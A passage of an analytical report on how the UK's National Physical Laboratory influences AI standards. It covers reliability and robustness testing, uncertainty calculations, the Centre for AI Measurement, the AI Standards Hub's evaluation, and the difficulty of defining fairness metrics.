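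Reliability is hard to measure because failures are rare. If a system fails in none of 300 representative tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. Bringing that limit down to 0.1% takes about 3,000 tests without a failure. NPL could make a strong case that a reliability standard should account for this, because otherwise developers could claim far more than their tests had shown.

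The clearest public example of NPL giving this kind of advice is in a much narrower field, a new standard on the automatic monitoring of pollen and fungal spores. NPL is contributing guidance on quantifying the accuracy and uncertainty of the machine learning involved. People who monitor the air already work with instruments and measurement errors, so they probably need less persuading than a general AI committee.

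### Robustness

Robustness is how well an AI system keeps its performance when its inputs or conditions change. SC 42 covers it for neural networks in the ISO/IEC 24029 series. Part 1 outlines statistical, formal and empirical methods. Part 2 covers formal methods, which try to prove mathematically that a system has some property, whereas ordinary tests can only sample its behaviour.

A typical formal test starts from one input, x, and a distance, ε. The system f passes if f(x′) = f(x) for every input x′ within ε of x.

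Suppose a simple system takes two sensor readings, a and b, and rejects a part if 3a − 2b is above zero. For a part with a = 0.5 and b = 0.6, the score is 1.5 − 1.2 = 0.3, so the system rejects it. If each reading can change by up to ε, the score is lowest when a falls by ε and b rises by ε, which makes it 0.3 − 5ε. The system passes at ε = 0.05, because the score cannot fall below 0.05, but fails at ε = 0.08, because the score can fall to −0.1 and the part would no longer be rejected.

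A real neural network has too many inputs and layers for such a simple calculation. One formal method, abstract interpretation, starts with a range for each input and works out the range of possible results layer by layer. If everything in the final range leads to the same answer, the system passes. The calculated ranges tend to be wider than the true ones, so this method sometimes fails to prove that a robust system is robust.

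Levene and colleagues valued formal verification for its "provable guarantees", but noted that it must account for how AI systems differ from ordinary software. The guarantees cover only whether the answer stays the same near x, not whether it is correct, and they depend on someone choosing a sensible ε.

Metrology can help with that choice. Suppose each sensor in the example has a standard uncertainty of 0.04, meaning that its errors have a standard deviation of 0.04. The system fails the formal test if ε is set to twice that, 0.08. But the worst case occurs only if both sensors are badly wrong in opposite directions. If their errors are independent and normally distributed, the standard uncertainty of the score is √((3 × 0.04)² + (2 × 0.04)²), or about 0.14. The score of 0.3 is roughly two standard uncertainties from zero, so there is only about a 2% chance that sensor error has led the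 system to reject a part it should have accepted.

A manufacturer might want both results. The formal test finds the worst case, however unlikely, which matters if an attacker can choose the inputs. The uncertainty calculation shows how often ordinary sensor errors would change the answer.

Both calculations assume the model is sound, which Adel and colleagues warned against in 2024. They set out seven requirements for evaluating uncertainty in machine learning. The model must be flexible enough to capture the patterns in its data and must work on new data. The evaluation has to include random variation, the effects of too little data, and input uncertainty that propagates through the model. The method should be principled and should work for large models. They conceded that attempts to reduce the computation usually sacrifice some of the principles.

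The requirement about too little data matters most for robustness, because real changes are often much larger than any ε. One of their examples is a system that detects ships from camera images. If it were trained on images from the Antarctic and then used in warm waters, the vessels and light would be different. Its stated uncertainty should then rise, and a formal proof based on the Antarctic images would not cover the new ones.

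In their 2025 report, Adel and colleagues suggested testing for this by training a system on one dataset and trying it on another with different characteristics. They advised that owners of a system that cannot adapt should at least know its limits, and suggested switching it off in conditions where it might do harm. There is no public evidence that NPL has proposed this test to the group responsible for the 24029 series.

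## How a measurement institute gains influence, and what limits it

NPL can influence the text of a standard even without a vote or an editor's post in SC 42. It can offer a committee a method that works, pay for its scientists' time on committees, bring together the people who write standards, or persuade other NMIs to make the same case in their own countries. The money and effort spent on this work are easy to trace, but it is usually hard to tell what effect they had on a standard's wording.

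### Research before drafting

Standards bodies call the research that comes before a draft "pre-normative". In slides for an October 2024 panel, NPL's Bhandari (2024) described this research as fundamental to standardisation. A committee has no laboratory, so it relies on others to check that a test gives the same result in different places. An institute that brings a proven method saves the drafters work, and they may well adopt much of it.

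NPL's main source of such methods is now likely to be the Centre for AI Measurement, which the government announced in January 2026 and NPL opened on 10 November. The contract notice from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026), lists a value of £10.5 million excluding VAT for the four years from April 2026 to March 2030, or about £2.6 million a year. DSIT awarded the contract without a competition, on the grounds that for technical reasons it had no reasonable alternative to NPL.

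For this money, NPL is to help people create new testing tools, research ways to evaluate AI (especially highly capable systems), support companies that develop assurance products, and coordinate knowledge sharing. The performance indicators include at least three research outputs a year. DSIT does not mention standards committees in its description of the work, although NPL says the Centre will work with the standards community. ITPro's *What the UK's new Centre for AI Measurement means for the future* gave the aim as "scientifically rigorous standards for AI models", but NPL can only supply the methods, which a committee then has to turn into standards.

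NPL asked outsiders which problems the Centre should tackle first. According to Crick's (2026) blog post *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK*, the call for evidence opened in early September and closed on 9 October. The call asked developers, buyers, regulators, standards bodies and others what they could not currently test, what stood in the way and where public support would help. It focused on methods, measures, tools and test facilities rather than governance.

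Two talks on the programme for the November launch were about "measurement protocols". NPL's programme gives only their titles, but a protocol is presumably a written procedure that fixes what testers measure and how they measure it and calculate the uncertainty. One of the speakers, James Adams, works on testing the facial recognition systems that police use, including how their performance varies between demographic groups. A general framework might call for a police force to check for bias, while a protocol would also specify how many comparisons to run for each group, which error to count and how large a gap between groups has to be to count as meaningful.

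Suppose a system makes 10 false matches in 10,000 comparisons for one group and 16 in 10,000 for another. The second rate is 60% higher, but the difference is only 6 matches, and if the comparisons are independent, its standard uncertainty is about √(10 + 16), or 5 matches. The testers would need more comparisons before they could say that the system treats the groups differently.

NPL's programme does not mention offering any protocol to ART/1 or SC 42, and it would be early for that. ART/1's deputy chair, Adam Leon Smith, was due to join the panel straight after the two talks, so the committee should at least know about them. A new standard can take 36 months to reach the approval stage, so a project that started after March 2027 and took that long would get there only after NPL's four-year contract had ended. To reach that stage before then, NPL needs either a protocol ready within months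 or a committee that works unusually fast.

### Time on committees

The most direct way for NPL to gain influence is to send a scientist to ART/1 and the working groups, and the best evidence that this has worked is TR 18145, the European report on sustainable AI. It also takes a lot of staff time. An expert who spent half a day a week on each of two drafts for 46 weeks and attended two week-long international meetings would use 56 days, about a quarter of a working year. At the same rate, covering all 110 documents that BSI listed for ART/1 in June 2026 would occupy 14 people full-time.

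Large technology companies can afford to take part in standards work. Google DeepMind, for example, has a "Frontier Standards and Governance Lead", who spoke at a UK standards summit in March 2026. Small firms, charities and even regulators find it much harder. Regulators told the organisers of the AI Standards Hub that they lacked the time to influence standards. Outsiders interviewed for *AI Standards Hub Evaluation 2023* (Taylor, Caeiro and Pagnacco, 2023) called the standards world "impenetrable", and one complained that standards organisations handed newcomers "very boring documents" with no introduction.

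NPL can pay a few scientists to attend committee meetings, which most charities cannot, but it acknowledges in its position paper that national metrology institutes have neither the money nor the staff of the big technology companies. If NPL uses its place on the committees to ask for more testing, small firms will bear much of the cost, and few of them will be at the meetings to object.

Small organisations can also influence standards. James Gealy works for SaferAI, a small non-profit. According to the AI Standards Hub's *Global Summit 2026* page, he co-leads JTC 21's standard on AI risk management and edits SC 42's document on benchmarking and red-teaming advanced language models. Both subjects are close to NPL's own. One person who works on a draft for years can have more say over it than an institute whose experts each comment occasionally, so NPL might gain more from one editor's post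 than from wider attendance.

### The AI Standards Hub

NPL's best-known work in bringing people together is the AI Standards Hub, which it runs with BSI and the Alan Turing Institute. The Hub offers a database of standards and policies, events and forums, training, and research. It focuses especially on groups that seldom take part in standards work, such as small firms and charities. The Hub can change a standard only through the people it informs.

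The Hub's pilot ran from October 2022 to March 2023 with about £1.3 million from the government. By the end, its database covered 346 standards, 869 people had opened accounts, and 13 events had drawn 801 live attendees. Its most direct involvement in drafting was recommending that users comment on four draft standards. Visitors clicked through to BSI's drafts 793 times, but Taylor and colleagues did not report how many then commented or how many comments were accepted.

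Taylor and colleagues work for Oxford Information Labs, a consultancy that DSIT hired to evaluate the pilot. They based the evaluation on a survey, 16 interviews, a questionnaire for the organisations running the Hub, and those organisations' monitoring reports. DSIT had set up the Hub and paid for the pilot, and it also conducted the survey and interviews, so the evaluation was less independent than the use of an outside consultancy suggests. Only 29 people, about 3% of account holders, answered the survey.

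Respondents scored most statements from 1 to 10. The evaluators counted 6 to 10 as positive, 5 as neutral and 1 to 4 as negative.

| What respondents scored | Replies | Positive | Neutral | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hub's resources met their expectations | 28 | 61% | 25% | 14% |
| The Hub helps the UK AI community to influence and engage with standards | 25 | 68% | 20% | 12% |
| The Hub helps give the UK an internationally recognised voice in AI standards | 24 | 67% | 17% | 17% |
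| The same statement, printed a second time | 25 | 56% | 24% | 20% |

The last row is probably a mistake. The questionnaire had two similar statements, about the UK's voice in market behaviour and in policy decisions, and the 56% most likely belongs to one of them. The 67% quoted in the summary represents 16 people. The respondents were not a random sample of users, since people who had lost interest in the Hub were less likely to reply, and even a random sample of that size would give a 95% confidence interval of about 47% to 82%. Taylor and colleagues advised caution with the percentages.

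The bigger problem is that the survey recorded whether users thought the Hub was helping, and nobody checked whether any standard had changed. Most of the people interviewed said they could not judge the Hub's effect even on the adoption of standards. When the government publicised the results, it claimed that the Hub had "helped the UK have an internationally recognized voice" in developing AI standards, as MLex reported in *UK's AI Standards Hub shown to be having global influence, government says*. The evaluation supports only the claim that most of a small group of users thought so.

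The organisations running the Hub also wanted better evidence, and suggested measuring the percentage increase in UK participation in standards work. That would be an improvement on asking users for their impressions, but it would still not show what the extra participants achieved.

Since the pilot, the Hub has held two international summits. The second, in Glasgow on 16 and 17 March 2026, brought together NPL, senior staff from ISO and IEC, and Sebastian Hallensleben, the chair of JTC 21. Paul Duncan and Stacie Hoffmann of NPL joined officials from Canada, Singapore and the United States to compare how their countries test AI. NPL also ran a workshop with the non-profit Partnership on AI to collect evidence on what assurance providers and their customers lacked. Pratt wrote in *Can assurance help build AI systems that we can trust* that the workshop built on NPL's plans for the Centre.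 NPL asked about similar gaps in its call for evidence six months later, so the summit may well have shaped its research.

It is hard to find a summit that changed a standard. The AI Standards Hub's first summit, in London in March 2025, gave people already working on sustainable AI another chance to meet. The Hub's *Global Summit 2025* page lists Valerie Livina of NPL as a speaker, along with the AI lead at France's environment ministry and the chair of an IEEE group on AI's environmental impacts. The ministry had published its roadmap on sustainable AI, with Livina as a contributor, the month before.

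### Other metrology institutes

A UK comment carries one country's weight. If NMIs in Germany, France, South Korea and the United States persuaded their own national committees to make the same comment, SC 42's working group would hear it from five countries. This is probably the most that cooperation between NMIs could achieve in SC 42, but no public document shows that they have tried it.

The documented cooperation among NMIs is in research. NPL led the writing of a ten-year plan for AI and machine learning within the research agenda of Mathmet, the European network of NMIs for mathematics and statistics. The plan calls for a quality framework to guide the choice of model, support software checks, and address the quality and origin of data. It also calls for a standard interface for benchmarking, validating and certifying machine learning models, which would let a laboratory run the same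 tests on models from different suppliers without rebuilding its equipment each time. The interface is an obvious subject for a standards committee, but so far it is only part of a research agenda.

NPL has also played a large part in at least four European projects on uses of AI, covering heart-rhythm recordings, mammograms, wearable devices and pollen. The pollen project matters most here because it is probably the basis for NPL's advice on the new standard for automatic pollen monitoring. If so, it is a complete example of the research route, in which NMIs work out how to measure something and a committee then asks for the result. Everyone in the field already agreed on what a pollen count was.

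The data quality task group that Duncan co-chairs at the BIPM, the International Bureau of Weights and Measures, has a wider reach. It also covers the "FAIR" principles, under which data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. The Metre Convention, the 1875 treaty on measurement, created the BIPM and had 64 member states and 36 associates in 2024, according to Bhandari. If the group agrees on a common way to describe the quality of a dataset, NMIs worldwide could start using it. Their experts could then propose it to SC 42 as existing practice, which is easier to win support for than a new idea.

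NMIs also have competition. A network of government AI institutes, originally set up to work on AI safety, renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025. Its UK member, the AI Security Institute, also coordinates the network, as MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025) reported. According to the institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the network has ten members and completed its first guidance on best practice in July 2026. The Centre's contract also emphasises highly capable AI, so its work overlaps with the institute's, and a committee looking for British advice on measuring advanced AI can now choose between them. The two bodies do talk to each other, and NPL invited one of the institute's deputy directors to speak at the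 Centre's launch.

### NPL's case for itself

NPL's strongest argument is its independence. It says in the position paper that national metrology institutes (NMIs) can work across competing companies "without self-interest impacting output". That is fair on most questions, since a developer may oppose a test because its product would fail, while NPL has no competing AI model.

NPL has some commercial interest in AI standards, though a much weaker one than a developer's. Its *Trustworthy AI* page offers consultancy and mentions that a company makes NPL's self-validating thermocouple under licence. NPL also plans an on-demand service that would give customers confidence in specific aspects of their AI systems. If a standard required uncertainty statements, more companies might pay for help in producing them, and ART/1 members would be entitled to ask about that interest. NPL is also less independent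 of government than of industry. The government funds the Centre and wants it to speed up the adoption of AI, and NPL said the Centre should give the UK "a distinct competitive advantage".

The second argument is rigour, though NPL admits that thoroughness makes rapid work difficult. The Dutch metrology institute VSL saw the same problem in standards generally. Its account of the 2026 summit, *Metrology as a cornerstone for trustworthy AI*, contrasts fast-moving AI with slow, consensus-based committees. Rigour is still worthwhile if NPL applies it to work that lasts. A benchmark for one generation of chatbots may be out of date before the committee votes on it, but a method for calculating the uncertainty of a test score will still be useful after the systems it was first used on have been replaced.

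NPL also says that continuing certification of AI systems is probably outside an NMI's remit. An institute that does not issue certificates gains nothing by making them harder to get, but certifiers will be the first to discover which clauses do not work in practice, and NPL will have to hear about it from them. However, the same paper says NMIs can test systems throughout their development and use. It may be difficult to keep this separate from continuing certification once customers are paying for the testing.

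The most important limit may be a shortage of socio-technical expertise, meaning knowledge of how AI affects people and institutions. NPL says most NMIs are unlikely to have this expertise in-house and should find partners. Yet its example of a landmark NMI document, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, concentrates on those effects. The framework is the best-known contribution to AI governance by any metrology institute, and by NPL's account most NMIs could not produce something like it alone.

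### When nobody agrees what to measure

Metrologists begin by defining the quantity they want to measure, but many of the properties people want from AI, such as fairness, have no agreed definition. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for loans, and 50 in the first group and 20 in the second would repay. A bank's AI system predicts this perfectly and approves exactly those 70 people. The system favours the first group if fairness means equal approval rates, which are 50% and 20%, but it is perfectly fair if fairness means treating people who would repay equally, because it approves all of them in both groups. Both results are exact, so more data or a better uncertainty calculation would not settle which definition the standard should use.

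Hoffmann acknowledged the problem in *Getting the Measure of AI*, writing that organisations were unsure how to choose the right metrics. She set out principles from a meeting of experts that NPL had hosted, including judging a system by its purpose and the consequences of failure, and measuring real-world effects rather than the model alone. NPL has also made defining "what is being measured" part of the Centre's job. In effect, its answer is that people can agree on a quantity to measure once they have narrowed the question to a particular use.

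That works for pollen counters and heart monitors, but SC 42 mostly writes standards for every kind of AI. Hallensleben's talk at the 2026 summit was about the challenge of standardising meaningful metrics across many fields and uses, as European work moves from managing risk towards measuring quality. A general standard could still require testers to state which measure of fairness they used, why they chose it and how uncertain the result is. If the makers of two systems had chosen different measures, the systems would still not be comparable, but a buyer could see that the measures differed.

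Metrology can also handle properties that have no single underlying quantity. In a Rockwell hardness test, a machine presses a specified tip into a piece of metal with a specified force, and the depth of the dent gives the hardness. Other tips and forces give other scales, and none of them is the true hardness. Engineers still rely on the numbers because everyone follows the same procedure. NPL's measurement protocols could provide a shared procedure for robustness, where the choice is largely technical. Choosing a procedure for fairness, however, means deciding which of the bank's rejected applicants have a legitimate complaint, and a metrologist has no more authority to decide that than anyone else on the committee.
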